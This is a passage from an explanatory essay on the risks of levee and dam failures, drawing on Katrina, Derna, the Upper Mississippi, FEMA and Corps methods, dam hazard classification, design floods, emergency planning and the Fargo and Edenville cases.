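The number of people in the flood is also an estimate. Boyd estimates that around 80,000 people stayed in New Orleans and nearly 7,000 in neighbouring St. Bernard Parish. If all of them had been in the water's path, 600 to 700 deaths would be a death rate of 0.7 to 0.8%. Some were on dry ground, so the true rate was higher, and Boyd also arrives at about 1%. The rate for a single neighbourhood is less certain, because a small error in the number who stayed there changes it a lot. Boyd's main result, that depth and speed explain much of the variation in the death rate, still agrees with the earlier study. Age and race also mattered in his analysis, whereas Jonkman and colleagues had found little effect from race.

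The hurricane warning saved far more people than the levees' failure killed. Around 400,000 people lived in the flooded parts of the two parishes. If nobody had left and 1% had died, about 4,000 people would have been killed.

### One city, several death tolls

After Katrina the federal government rebuilt New Orleans's defences to withstand a storm surge with a 1% annual chance. Miller, Jonkman and Van Ledden (2015), in *Risk to life due to flooding in post-Katrina New Orleans*, estimated how many people would die if the new system failed. They studied the central part of the city, where about 221,000 people lived in 2010. For each of several breaches they modelled the flood, then applied death rates derived from the Katrina data. They also gave each scenario a yearly probability:

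| Where the defences fail | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Lakefront, first location | 1 in 300 |
| Lakefront, second location | 1 in 300 |
| Industrial Canal, after a barrier gate fails to close | 1 in 500 |
| Mississippi levee, in a hurricane surge | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mississippi levee, in a river flood | 1 in 1,000 |
| Several breaches on the lake and canal | 1 in 5,000 |

Together these come to about 1 in 90. The estimated death toll ranges from about 100 to nearly 500, and the worst floods come from the Mississippi. Miller (2011), in an earlier thesis with the same title, gave a range from 50 deaths for a canal breach to 450 for a breach during a river flood. A surge passes fairly quickly, but high water on the Mississippi can last several weeks, and the city would keep filling until someone closed the breach.

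Miller's thesis estimates an average of roughly two deaths a year across all scenarios. Dividing that by the 1-in-90 chance of a failure gives an average of about 180 deaths per failure. A breach in a river flood would kill two and a half times as many people, and a canal breach less than a third as many, so a plan based on 180 deaths would be badly wrong in either case.

The estimates also depend heavily on how many people leave. The 450 deaths are 2% of the about 22,500 people who stay, a tenth of the district's population. If a fifth stayed, the same flood would kill about 900.

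The probabilities are the weakest part of the work. Miller and colleagues took them from the design standards instead of a full analysis of the structures, and assumed that a levee or wall was much less likely to give way early than to fail by overtopping. The new defences have stricter specifications, which supports that assumption. But in 2005 several of the city's walls collapsed before the water reached the top, and if the new ones share any of that weakness, the chance of a sudden breach is higher than the table implies.

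### When the levee breaks early

A levee breach is most dangerous when it happens before the water reaches the top, because people still expect the levee to hold. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers found in 2018 that breaches before and after overtopping begins flood similar areas to similar depths and do similar economic damage, but it estimated 50% more deaths from breaches before overtopping. People have an obvious reason to leave when a river is running over a levee, but when the water is only halfway up, officials may not think a breach is imminent, and few people will have left.

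A modest difference in evacuation is enough to produce that 50%. If 80% of a town leaves when the river is about to overtop the levee, but only 70% leaves when the levee breaks early, the share of people still there rises from 20% to 30%. With the same flood and the same death rate among those who stay, 50% more people die. If nobody left before the early breach, five times as many would die as in the overtopping flood.

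Once a levee breaks, people have little chance to make up for a late warning. Water moving at 2 m a second reaches a house 100 m away in 50 seconds. In New Orleans, most people had left because of the hurricane before any levee failed, but a river levee can break on a day when the weather gives people no reason to leave.

The Corps rated 76 of its levee systems as high or very high risk, and about 5 million people lived or worked behind them. Of these systems, 80% had at least one defect likely to cause a breach before overtopping, compared with 16% of its low-risk systems. This difference is partly due to the rating method, because the Corps counts the likelihood of a breach when it assigns the rating. Population matters too, since over half of the 76 systems had more than 10,000 people behind them.

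The Corps expected breaches at most of its levees to kill few people or none. It estimated between one and about a hundred deaths for 28% of its levees, and hundreds or thousands for 2%, with more than 2,000 in the worst case. Many communities were poorly prepared for a sudden breach. Nearly 7 million of the 11 million people behind Corps levees were in places without a detailed flood-warning plan, and more than 3 million were in communities generally unaware that a levee could fail or overflow.

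These figures are now eight years old, and the Corps had assessed only about 73% of its levees when it published them. It promised periodic updates, but there seems to be no later edition. The 2025 Infrastructure Report Card states that about 31% of all American levee systems have had a risk assessment, and that just over 3% of the levees inspected outside the Corps's own portfolio are at high or very high risk. The Corps and the Federal Emergency Management Agency also update a public database after inspections, according to the U.S. Government Accountability Office in *National Levee Database* (2025), so the record for a particular levee may be more recent than 2018.

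## Comparing a failed protection with no protection at all

Engineers find out whether a levee or dam made a flood worse by simulating the same flood with the structure failing, with it holding, and without it. The rain, river flow, terrain and buildings stay the same in every run, so any difference in depth, damage or deaths comes from the structure.

As in the Corps's teaching example, subtracting the holding run from the breach run gives the harm caused by the failure, and subtracting the no-structure run from the breach run shows whether people would have been better off that day without the structure. Subtracting the holding run from the no-structure run gives the harm the structure prevents when it works.

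Incremental risk puts a yearly figure on the cost of failure. For a flood of one size it is

chance of the flood × chance that the structure fails in it × (loss if it fails − loss if it holds),

and the analyst adds up the results over all sizes of flood. In the Corps's example, with a flood every fifteen years, a breach in one flood out of seven and 70 more deaths when the levee fails than when it holds, the incremental risk is 1/15 × 1/7 × 70, or about 0.67 deaths a year. The rest of the levee's one death a year comes from the 5 people who die in that flood even if the levee holds.

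Compared with no levee, the same levee saves a net three lives a year. A breach kills 15 more people than the flood would have killed without a levee, which adds an average of 0.14 deaths a year. The levee saves 55 lives each time it holds back a flood, or an average of 3.14 a year.

Incremental risk is still the right figure for an owner deciding on repairs, who is usually choosing between a weak levee and a sound one. But it can't show that building the levee was a mistake. If a low farm levee breaks and lets in only the water that would have flooded the fields without it, its incremental risk is above zero, even though the breach did no more harm than having no levee.

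The no-structure run takes the most guesswork, because often nobody has seen the river without the structure for decades. The modeller has to decide whether other levees nearby stay in place, whether the riverbed and the land go back to their old heights, and how many people would live there.

### FEMA's "natural valley"

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has a standard method for the no-structure run, which it uses to draw flood insurance maps. FEMA's *Guidance for Flood Risk Analysis and Mapping, Levees* (2022) calls it the Natural Valley Procedure and applies it to levees that lack accreditation. The modeller leaves the embankment in the terrain but lets the river flow on both sides of it, then maps the area that the 1% flood would cover. Where levees line both banks, the modeller treats them one at a time and assumes that the other stands. The procedure needs no data from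 the levee's owner, so FEMA also falls back on it when the owner has none.

Until 2013, FEMA treated every unaccredited levee as having no effect on flooding behind it. Its mapping teams can now divide a levee into stretches and choose a method for each. For a stretch with known defects or poor records, they can model breaches instead, with one near the upstream end, one near the downstream end, and more if these miss part of the hazard. Each breach normally goes down to the base of the levee and is at least 100 feet wide in clay and 500 feet in sand. The teams then combine the floods from all the breaches into one map. Land inside the natural valley that stays dry under the chosen methods becomes Zone D, FEMA's label for a possible but undetermined hazard.

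When the teams model rainwater that collects behind the levee, they assume that the levee holds. So FEMA may use all three runs on a single levee, but it doesn't subtract one from another, and its breach method doesn't estimate how likely a breach is.

The natural valley analysis, which models the river without the levee, can understate the danger. Removing the whole of a long levee from the model lets the river spread out, which lowers its level. In a real breach, most of the levee still stands and holds the river up, so the water behind it may end up higher than in the natural valley analysis. FEMA revised the guidance in 2022 to let teams run the analysis stretch by stretch where this happens.

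At some levees, the 1% flood would peak at the same height behind the levee whether or not it was there, for instance because the river overtops it so deeply that the water on both sides levels out. FEMA calls these levees "hydraulically insignificant".

### Derna, 2023

Derna, a Libyan city of about 100,000 people, lies at the mouth of Wadi Derna, a river that flows only after heavy rain. A Yugoslav company built two earth dams in the valley above the city between 1973 and 1977. In 1998 observers saw cracks in the dams, and Italian engineers recommended repairs and a third dam upstream, according to the engineering case study *Abu Mansour & Al-Bilad Dams (Libya, 2023)*. The repairs were never made, and the third dam was never built.

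On the night of 10 September 2023, Storm Daniel, a Mediterranean cyclone, filled both reservoirs until they overflowed, and both dams failed. *Modelling and Validation of the Derna Dam Break Event* (Annunziato, Santini and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 4,345 confirmed deaths and 8,500 people missing by late November.

*The September 2023 flood in Derna, Libya*, a conference abstract by Dente, Armon and Shmilovitz (2024), lists three runs: the dams overflow and collapse, the dams overflow and stand, and there are no dams. It gives a result only for collapse compared with no dams. *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster*, the full paper by the same researchers (Armon, Shmilovitz and Dente, 2025), covers only those two runs. Neither gives results for dams that overflow and stand, so the dams' incremental risk can't be calculated from their figures.

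There is no public record of flow in Wadi Derna, so the researchers reconstructed the flood. They estimated the rain from satellite data, corrected with Libyan rain gauges, and fed it into a model of how water runs off the land. They adjusted that model until the upper reservoir filled at about the time eyewitness accounts implied. Then they ran the resulting flood through a second model, of water moving down the valley and through the city, once with the upper dam breaking and once with both dams removed from the terrain. They also left the lower dam out of the breach run, because it held only a fifteenth as much water as the upper one.

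| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 1,400 m³ per second | Peak flow of the flood arriving at the upper dam, before any failure |
| About 12,400 m³ per second | Peak flow at the valley's mouth in the breach run, eight times the peak with no dams |
| 40% larger | Populated area flooded, breach against no dams (Dente and colleagues) |
| 67% larger | Area flooded within the city, breach against no dams (Armon and colleagues) |
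| 2 to 5 m deeper | Greatest depth over most of the flooded area, breach against no dams |
| Almost 20 times | Number of buildings in water powerful enough to do substantial damage, breach against no dams |

The 1,400 figure is the size of the natural flood, with a range of 1,160 to 1,550, and doesn't include the effect of the dams' failure. The upper dam's spillway could pass less than 200. The two area figures come from different stages of the work and cover different ground, so the second doesn't correct the first. With either figure, eight times the flow covered less than twice the area, because most of the extra water made the flood deeper and faster.

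Armon and colleagues wrote in their summary that the dam failures amplified the damage nearly 20-fold, and a Hebrew University of Jerusalem press release, *How the failure of two dams amplified the Derna Flood tragedy* (2025), used "nearly twentyfold" for the disaster as a whole. The 20-fold figure refers only to the number of fully damaged buildings. The researchers counted a building as fully damaged if the flood's stream power there exceeded 1,000 watts per square metre. Stream power is the friction of the water on the ground multiplied by the water's speed. Because friction rises roughly with the square of the speed, doubling the speed multiplies stream power by about eight.

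They chose a threshold of 1,000 because most of the buildings that Storm Daniel destroyed stood in water above that level in the breach run. The threshold is therefore based on the same flood it is used to measure. A lower one would probably shrink the ratio, because more buildings in the no-dam run would pass it. The number of buildings below the threshold was similar in the two runs. The area figures also show a large difference, though. About 40% of the area flooded in the breach run passed the threshold, against less than 5% of the much smaller area flooded in the no-dam run, so the violent part of the flood was at least 13 times as large in the breach run.

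The breach run also fits what happened reasonably well. The simulated flood reached 912 of the 1,015 destroyed buildings shown on a United Nations map made from satellite images. Nobody can check the no-dam run this way, but both runs use the same rain and the same rather coarse terrain, so some of the errors should cancel in the ratio of their results.

None of these figures is a ratio of deaths, and that ratio could be higher or lower than twenty. The breach run peaked four hours later than the no-dam run, well into the night. According to *Abu Mansour & Al-Bilad Dams (Libya, 2023)*, the lower dam broke first and its flood drove people to higher ground. The upper dam broke at around 2:40 a.m. and sent down a bigger wave, which reached many places where people had thought they were safe. Warnings were late and often wrong, and some didn't tell people in the most flood-prone areas to move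 uphill.

### Would sound dams have helped?

Dente and colleagues listed a run in which the dams overflow but stand, without giving a result. A separate reconstruction by Nemnem, Tanim and colleagues (2025), *How extreme rainfall and failing dams unleashed the Derna flood disaster*, addresses that case. They combined models of the rain, the flood and the dams' stability with satellite images and eyewitness accounts. They found that even structurally sound dams would have given minimal protection against so much water, and that the collapse released a surge that made the disaster much worse.

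The figures in *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* seem slightly more favourable to a sound dam. The upper reservoir could hold about 21 million cubic metres and the flood brought about 39 million, so a dam that stood would have held back more than half the water. The reservoir did not fill until three hours after the flood's peak, so it would have stored the heaviest flow, and only the later, smaller flow would have run over the top. At the high estimate of 55 million cubic metres, the dam would have held back less than 40% of the flood.

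The two reconstructions may differ mainly over how much water came down the valley. In a large enough storm, the reservoir is already full when the peak arrives, and the peak passes over the dam almost undiminished. In either case, even a sound earth dam would have needed a spillway able to carry most of the overflow to survive hours of overtopping.

### How rare was the storm?

Published estimates of how rare the storm was vary widely. Armon and colleagues put the day's rain over the valley at less than a 1-in-80-year event and the flood at a 1-in-30 to 1-in-50-year event. *Abu Mansour & Al-Bilad Dams (Libya, 2023)* puts the storm at rarer than 1 in 1,000 years. Nemnem and colleagues call the rainfall unprecedented, and a 2023 World Weather Attribution study, which Armon and colleagues dispute, put it at about 1 in 600 years.

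Part of the disagreement is over how much rain fell. The case study reports that about 14 inches (350 mm) fell on the valley. Armon and colleagues put the rainfall there at less than about 200 mm a day, and they place the region's highest reading, 414 mm, outside the valley. Their method is meant for dry regions with short records, but their 1-in-80-year estimate is extrapolated from 21 years of satellite data. Cyclones as deep as Daniel pass near Derna about three times a decade, although all the deeper ones since 1950 came between January and May, when the sea is cooler.

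Estimates of the valley's floods have varied just as much. When engineers designed the dams in the 1970s, the estimated 1-in-1,000-year flood was 14 million cubic metres. A 2003 estimate raised it to 67 million. Storm Daniel's flood of 39 million in 2023 would have been almost impossible by the first estimate and much less unusual by the second. Annunziato and colleagues also cite a runoff model that gave 53 million for a storm in October 1945, which would make the 2023 flood the smaller of the two.

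How rare the storm was matters a good deal to whether the dams were a bad idea, but not to the comparison between runs, which all use the same storm. Over the 46 years the dams stood, a 1-in-40-year flood had a 69% chance of happening at least once, and a 1-in-600-year flood had a 7% chance.

### When protection lowers the average loss

A structure that makes some floods worse can still be worth having if it stops enough of the others. Call the yearly chance of a damaging flood f₀ without the structure and f₁ with it, and the average loss in such a flood L₀ and L₁. The structure lowers the average yearly loss only if

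f₁ × L₁ < f₀ × L₀, or L₁/L₀ < f₀/f₁.

A levee reduces the average annual loss only if it cuts the frequency of floods by a larger factor than it raises the loss from each flood. For example, if open land floods one year in ten and loses $10 million each time, and behind a levee it floods one year in a hundred and loses $50 million, the levee halves the average annual loss, from $1 million to $500,000.

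| | Chance of a flood each year | Loss in each flood | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Levee | 1 in 100 | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Levee at break-even | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Levee that fails twice as often as planned | 1 in 50 | $50 million | $1 million |

Each failure is five times worse than a flood on open land, but the average loss halves because the levee makes floods ten times rarer. The average loss would be the same with or without the levee if a failure cost $100 million, ten times the loss on open land. The last row shows that an error in the failure rate weakens the case for the levee as much as an error in the loss.

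Simulating the same flood with and without the levee would give a ratio smaller than five, because this levee fails only in the largest floods, and those would have done more than $10 million of damage on open land too. If the open land has nine floods costing about $6.7 million each and one costing $40 million in a typical century, the average is still $10 million. The levee stops the nine smaller floods but fails in the largest, raising the loss from $40 million to $50 million. The breach makes that flood 25% worse, and it is also true that failures behind this levee cost five times as much as the average flood without it.

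A very rough version of the same calculation is possible for Derna. Before the dams were built, severe floods hit the city in 1941, 1956, 1959 and 1968, or about once every nine years. If a flood that breaks the dams comes once in 40 years, as the lower estimates of rarity suggest, the dams reduce total damage only if a failure does less than about four and a half times the damage of one of the old floods. If such a flood comes once in 600 years, a failure could do almost 70 times as much damage as an old flood before the dams made the total worse. The breach run had almost 20 times as many badly damaged buildings as the same storm with no dams, and that storm with no dams was probably worse than a typical old flood. So the dams seem to increase total damage if they fail once in 40 years, and quite possibly reduce it if they fail once in 600. This comparison leaves out the dams' benefits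 for irrigation and drinking water, and it counts buildings, not lives.

The average also doesn't show how often losses occur or how large each one is. Over thirty years, the open land has a 96% chance of at least one flood, and the land behind the levee has a 26% chance. A town that loses $10 million every decade or so learns to put its houses on stilts and set money aside, and it may recover from that more easily than from a sudden loss of $50 million that almost nobody there had planned for.

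### Buildings that are worse off behind a levee

The Derna study covered one storm. A fuller test counts, for each building, both the floods that a levee stops and the floods it doesn't. Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016) did this in *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* for the Sny Island levees, which protect 459 square kilometres of mostly farmed floodplain.

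The team had described its method in an earlier conference abstract, *Integrated Hydraulic and Economic Modeling of Flood Inundation and Levee Impacts* (Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues, 2014). They simulated floods ranging from 1-in-2-year to 1-in-500-year. (A UC Davis press release, *Behind the Levee*, gives 1 in 400 for the largest.) They modeled each size of flood with the levees, without them, and with breaches, using levee-failure curves to set the likelihood of a breach. FEMA's damage software, Hazus, then estimated the loss to each building, as well as to crops and utilities. The levees' yearly benefit to a building is its expected yearly damage without them minus its expected yearly damage with them, across all flood sizes. If the benefit is negative, the building would be better off without the levees.

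The levees prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, most of it to farming. But up to 31% of homes, 22% of commercial buildings and 8% of farm buildings in the study area suffer more damage with the levees than without them. The added damage to these buildings totals $562,500 a year, about 1% of what the levees save.

The buildings that end up worse off stand on higher ground at the inland edge of the floodplain, which the river rarely reached before the levees were built. The levees raise the river in a 100-year flood by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 m, and by as much as 2.4 m in places, so if they fail, water reaches houses that used to be above it. Suppose a house would flood once in 300 years without levees. With the river 1.3 m higher, a 100-year flood reaches the house whenever the levee fails. If the levee fails in half of those floods, the house floods once in 200 years. A field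 beside the river that used to flood every few years gains far more from the levee than the house loses.

So a levee can clearly benefit a district as a whole but leave nearly a third of its homes worse off, and the owners probably don't know. The result is more reliable than the Derna ratio in one way, because it includes all the floods in which the levee holds. But it depends heavily on the failure curves, since a levee that hardly ever failed would leave few of these houses worse off. It also covers only financial losses. Counting deaths might make the levees look worse, because a breach gives less warning than a slow rise, or better, because water at the edge of a floodplain is usually shallow.

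The 31% doesn't include people outside the district. The levees also raise floodwater in neighbouring areas, by up to 8 feet (2.4 m) at the town of Hannibal, Missouri, in the team's models.

### Building behind the levee

These calculations hold the number of buildings fixed, but the levee effect can increase it, which FEMA calls a primary drawback of levees. If the value of property behind the levee in the $50 million example grows by 2% a year, the loss in a breach reaches the break-even $100 million in 35 years, although some of that growth might have happened on the open floodplain too. In Derna, new building spread into the old floodplain after the dams had made floods a distant memory, though Armon and colleagues say only that the dams "presumably" created the sense of security behind it. Pinter's example is Natomas, a largely undeveloped floodplain beside Sacramento that filled with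 billions of dollars of new construction after it got a levee. He called the levee a "field-of-dreams levee" and a mistake. He thinks levees make sense where people and valuable buildings are already packed closely together, as in downtown Sacramento.

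## How dam engineers plan for floods beyond the design

American dam engineers assume that any dam can fail, even one that meets every standard. They classify each dam by the harm its failure would cause, and that class largely determines how big a flood it must be able to pass. They also prepare for the dam to fail, with or without a flood. FEMA publishes guidelines on each of these steps for the state and federal agencies that regulate dams, but the agencies' rules still differ a good deal.

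### Classifying dams by what a failure would do

A dam's hazard potential is the harm that its failure would add to whatever the same flood or earthquake would do if the dam held. That definition comes from FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998), and it amounts to incremental risk with the probability left out. Failure here includes mistakes in operation, such as opening a gate too far. There are three classes:

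| Hazard potential | Deaths if the dam fails | Other losses if the dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None probable | Small, mostly to the owner's own property |
| Significant | None probable | Economic or environmental damage, or loss of services such as power and water |
| High | At least one probable | Any amount, including none |

The class doesn't depend on the dam's condition, so even a new dam in perfect repair has high hazard potential if it sits above a town. The task group that drew up the system insisted on the word "potential" so that the public wouldn't mistake the class for a judgment of the dam's safety. The United States had about 16,745 high-hazard-potential dams in 2025, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*, or a little under a fifth of the total.

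Before 1998, some agencies ranked dams A-B-C and others C-B-A, so the same letter could mean opposite things. The threshold for "high" ranged from no deaths to ten. The task group set it at one probable death. It didn't count the occasional angler or passer-by, because almost any release of water could endanger somebody.

A dam's hazard potential class depends on the worst realistic failure. If a dam broke in fine weather, the river channel might carry all the water away and nobody would die. If the same dam broke during a flood, when the channel was already full, the water might reach houses, so its hazard potential would be high. If a dam's failure would cause another dam downstream to fail, its class must be at least as high as the downstream dam's.

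The usual estimates of deaths from a dam failure take evacuation into account, but FEMA has engineers assume that nobody leaves. This keeps an owner from justifying a poor spillway with a good emergency phone list.

The system measures the loss from a dam failure only coarsely, putting a dam whose failure would probably kill one person in the same class as one whose failure would kill ten thousand. But it is better than the older practice of classifying dams by height or storage. FEMA's *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013) recommends that agencies stop choosing design floods by dam size, because a small dam above a crowded valley could face weaker requirements than a huge one in the wilderness.

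### Choosing the flood a dam must pass

The inflow design flood is the flood entering the reservoir that engineers use to set the height of a dam and the size of its spillway. It is the design event for floods. FEMA recommends a default for each class, and accepts a smaller flood if a detailed study supports one, down to a limit:

| Hazard potential | Default design flood | Smallest flood recommended after further study |
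|---|---|---|
| High | Probable maximum flood | 500-year flood |
| Significant | 1,000-year flood | 100-year flood |
| Low | 100-year flood | No set limit, if the owner can justify it |

The limits are low enough that a high-hazard dam can have a smaller design flood than a significant-hazard dam that has had no detailed study. A dam that can pass only the 500-year flood has about a 10% chance of receiving a larger one over 50 years.

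The probable maximum flood has no stated probability. It starts from the probable maximum precipitation, which is the most rain that could physically fall on an area of a given size, in a given time, at a particular place and season. To estimate it, meteorologists:

1. Collect the most extreme storms on record in the region.
2. Work out how much more rain each would have dropped if the air had held as much moisture as it can there.
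3. Move the storms, on paper, to the river basin above the dam, provided that its climate and terrain are similar, and adjust the moisture again.
4. Draw a curve over the largest totals for each duration and area.

Engineers then run that rain through a model of the basin to get the flood that would reach the reservoir.

The "maximum" in "probable maximum precipitation" is a little misleading, because the estimates get revised. Studies of single basins often produce estimates 5 to 25% below the regional figures that the National Weather Service published, and a few have been more than 50% below. Most revisions lower the estimate, but a record-breaking storm can raise it. Engineers can't check any of these estimates directly, since a storm that large has almost certainly never happened at the site.

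Engineers have also argued about whether the probable maximum flood is the right target. The first national guidelines, in 1979, called for dams whose failure could kill people to be designed for a flood with virtually no chance of being exceeded, and many engineers took this to mean the probable maximum flood. Critics replied that the money would often do more good if spent on preventing more likely kinds of failure. They had a point, because overtopping accounted for only about a third of dam failures in the 1985 count, and a bigger spillway does little for a weak foundation.

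Some states compromised by requiring dams to handle only a fraction of the probable maximum flood, such as half. FEMA wants them to stop because the probable maximum flood, and any fraction of it, is rarer in some parts of the country than in others. The same rule therefore protects some towns more than others, and nobody can say how much protection each town has.

### When a failure would add nothing

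An owner who wants a smaller design flood can try to show that, in a large enough flood, the dam's failure would add no deaths and no significant damage. The engineer simulates the probable maximum flood twice, once with the dam failing and once with it holding. If the failure adds neither, the engineer repeats the comparison with smaller floods until it adds one or the other. The largest flood in which it does becomes the design flood.

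Suppose a small dam stands above a village on a big river. The numbers here are invented.

| Flood | Depth in the village if the dam holds | Depth if it fails | Added by the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year | 0 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 500-year | 1.5 m | 2.1 m | 0.6 m |
| 1,000-year | 2.6 m | 2.9 m | 0.3 m |
| 5,000-year | 3.8 m | 3.85 m | 0.05 m |
| Probable maximum | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | 0 m |

In the biggest floods, the reservoir holds so little water compared with the river that a dam failure hardly raises the water level downstream. If the 0.3 m that failure adds in the 1,000-year flood counts as significant and the 0.05 m it adds in the 5,000-year flood doesn't, the design flood lies between the two. If 0.3 m doesn't count either, the design flood is smaller than the 1,000-year flood and the dam needs much less concrete. FEMA acknowledges much debate over what is significant and leaves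 the decision to engineering judgment.

Under this method, a flood beyond the design may destroy the dam, but engineers choose the design so that losing the dam in such a flood adds little harm. This works only for small reservoirs on large rivers. The failure of a dam like Teton, which stored far more water, would add terrible harm to any flood. The method also covers only failures in floods. If the dam in the example broke in dry weather, it would flood a village that had been dry, with people at home.

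FEMA advises against using a model run without the dam in this analysis. The levee effect may already have drawn people onto the land below, and the owner has to plan for whoever is there now or will be soon. That seems right for choosing a spillway, but it means the usual American method never tests whether the valley would have been better off without the dam.

Modifying a dam to withstand larger floods can also increase the harm downstream. Raising a dam lets it hold back a larger flood, but a larger wave comes down the valley if it breaks. Widening or lowering the spillway makes the dam safer in an extreme flood but sends more water downstream in smaller, more frequent floods. FEMA warns that a modification made only to satisfy the default standard could raise the risk to the public.

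Instead of using the defaults, some owners estimate a dam's total risk, across all flood sizes and ways of failing, and compare it with a level they consider tolerable. The Bureau of Reclamation has worked this way since about 1995. Most states still use the defaults, which are cheaper and easier to explain.

### Maps and emergency plans

No choice of design flood protects a dam against an earthquake, a hidden leak or a bomb, so owners of dangerous dams also plan for failure whatever the cause. An inundation map shows where the water would go. Engineers usually map either a "sunny-day" failure, which happens in fair weather, or a failure during a flood, according to *Simplified Inundation Maps for Emergency Action Plans*. The Bureau of Reclamation maps both for its dams. Its sunny-day case starts with the reservoir at the top of its normal storage, and its flood case can be as large as the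 probable maximum flood.

A dam failure during a flood usually puts more land under water, but a sunny-day failure can be more dangerous close to the dam because nobody expects it. Where money is short, the Association of State Dam Safety Officials accepts a single map of a sunny-day failure with the water at the top of the dam.

To plan an evacuation, emergency managers need a map of the flood's edge, along with the depth, the depth times velocity (DV) and the arrival time at each place. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Flood Inundation Mapping* distinguishes the time until the leading edge arrives from the time until the flow peaks. A sheriff can use the first to judge how long the roads will stay open, while the second matters more to someone who has already climbed to an upper floor.

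The emergency action plan sets out who does what. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013), a companion volume on emergency planning, lists six parts: call lists, a response process, a division of responsibilities, preparations, the inundation maps and appendices. The response begins with detection. An unattended dam needs instruments that measure the water level above and below it, with an alarm. The level below usually changes sooner after a breach. If the instruments lose power or contact, somebody has to stay at the dam until they are working again.

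Once someone has confirmed a problem, the owner assigns it one of four levels:

- High flow. The river is flooding, but nothing threatens the dam.
- Non-failure. Something is wrong that will not break the dam by itself, such as a new leak, a jammed gate or an intruder.
- Potential failure. The reservoir is nearing the top, a crack has opened across the embankment, or there is a verified bomb threat. There is still time to act.
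- Imminent failure. The dam has failed, is failing or is about to fail. Nobody can usually tell how long the breach will take, so emergency managers may assume that it has already happened.

Each level sets off a chain of telephone calls. FEMA recommends that nobody in the chain have more than three or four others to call. The owner calls the local emergency authority, which calls the police, the weather service and the people in the flood's path. Local officials, not the owner, order the evacuation. Owners can arrange to directly warn people at a house or campground just below the dam, who may have only minutes to escape.

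Much of the advice covers small problems that could delay a response. The plan should describe how to reach the dam if the access road crosses the flooded river, how to light the spillway at night, how to work the gates without mains power, and whom to call on a public holiday. FEMA wants owners to review the plan every year and update it after each exercise, and suggests tripping one of the alarms to start an annual test.

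### A breach assessment at Fargo and Moorhead

Fargo, North Dakota, and Moorhead, Minnesota, face each other across the Red River. A flood project there includes an earth dam upstream that holds floodwater back, lets a limited flow through the cities and sends the rest down a diversion channel. To get state permits, engineers had to show what would happen if the dam broke. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Plan B Dam Breach Assessment* describes their work step by step.

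The Corps chose two floods. One was the 1% flood, which peaks at about 980 cubic metres a second. The other peaks at 2,550, a little under half the probable maximum flood. The Corps expected this second flood to show the greatest contrast between a breach and no dam. In anything larger, operators would open the gates instead of keeping the river low in Fargo. The water levels on the two sides of the dam would then be closer together, and a breach would release less water.

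The dam is designed not to overtop in any flood up to the probable maximum, so the Corps assumed that a breach would start with water leaking through the embankment. In its model, the breach began as a pipe 30 cm across at the base, with the reservoir at its highest, and widened at rates measured for clay. Water moving at 3 m a second would cut about 0.9 m an hour downward and 0.3 m an hour sideways. The Corps modelled five breaches: one at a low spot, one on typical flat ground, one near the town of Comstock, and one beside the gates on each of the Wild Rice and Red rivers.

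The Corps routed the floods with a computer model that divided the land into cells, 240 m across in most places and 30 m near the city levees, and tracked the water's depth and speed in each. The Corps assumed that crews had raised the levees around both cities with emergency works. It also modeled the floods with no dam.

Minnesota treats floodwater as dangerous when its DV (depth times velocity) exceeds 7 square feet per second (0.65 m² per second), and North Dakota adopted the same test. This threshold is about a tenth of the level at which houses start to collapse. Water half a metre deep moving at 1.3 m a second reaches it and can knock an adult over.

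The table gives the results for the larger flood. The comparison column comes from a curve that the Corps drew over the peak flows of 14 past dam failures.

| Breach | Modelled peak flow (m³ per second) | Curve from past failures | Hours until water tops the Fargo levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low spot | 490 | 390 | 71 |
| Typical flat ground | 350 | 310 | 100 |
| Near Comstock | 2 | 20 | Never |
| Wild Rice River gates | 790 | 1,420 | 39 |
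| Red River gates | 1,910 | 3,010 | 10 |

On typical ground, the dangerous water reached about 400 m from the dam. Beyond that, the flood after a breach was smaller than the same flood would have been with no dam. Most people in Fargo would have hours to leave, or at least to get upstairs. None of the modelled breaches put dangerous water in five small communities near the dam. But most of the properties in one of them, St. Benedict, lie within 400 m of the embankment, so the Corps assumed that a breach beside it would put dangerous water there.

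The Corps judged that its peak flows were generally similar to those from past failures. That is fair for the low spot and the flat ground, but the flows for the two river breaches, which matter most, were well below the curve for past failures. They were also about a quarter and a third below a minimum that another federal agency recommends. If the real flow were larger than the Corps estimated, Fargo would probably have less than ten hours.

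A breach is more troubling in the 1% flood than in the larger flood. Without the dam, the raised levees keep the 1% flood out of the cities, but if the dam breaches at the Red River gates, water runs over the Fargo levee. The breach alone releases about 1,690 cubic metres a second, 1.7 times the flood's natural peak. In the larger flood, the breach releases less than the natural peak, and the levees would overflow even without the dam.

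The dam makes a big flood smaller even when it breaks, but a breach in a more ordinary flood could flood streets that would otherwise have stayed dry. The Corps concluded that a dam failure would not increase the overall extent of flooding, but its own simulation of the 1% flood seems to contradict that for the land behind the levees. The result depends on the emergency works, which crews might not finish in time, and the Corps planned to leave those works out of its formal evaluation. That evaluation would also estimate deaths. The current analysis doesn't estimate deaths or the probability that the dam will break.

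### Edenville and Sanford, 2020

Edenville Dam in Michigan was a 1920s earth embankment with high hazard potential. Its spillways could pass only about half the probable maximum flood. Federal regulators pressed the owner for years to enlarge them, and in 2018 revoked the dam's licence to generate power. The state then took over oversight and required a dam like this to pass half the probable maximum flood, so the unchanged spillways went from clearly inadequate to arguably adequate.

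On 19 May 2020, after heavy rain, the lake rose to a record height. At about 5:35 p.m. a section of the embankment slid away, although the water was still below the crest. The flood ran down to Sanford Dam, which overtopped and failed about two hours later. Around 10,000 people evacuated and nobody died, but the flood damaged or destroyed well over a thousand buildings.

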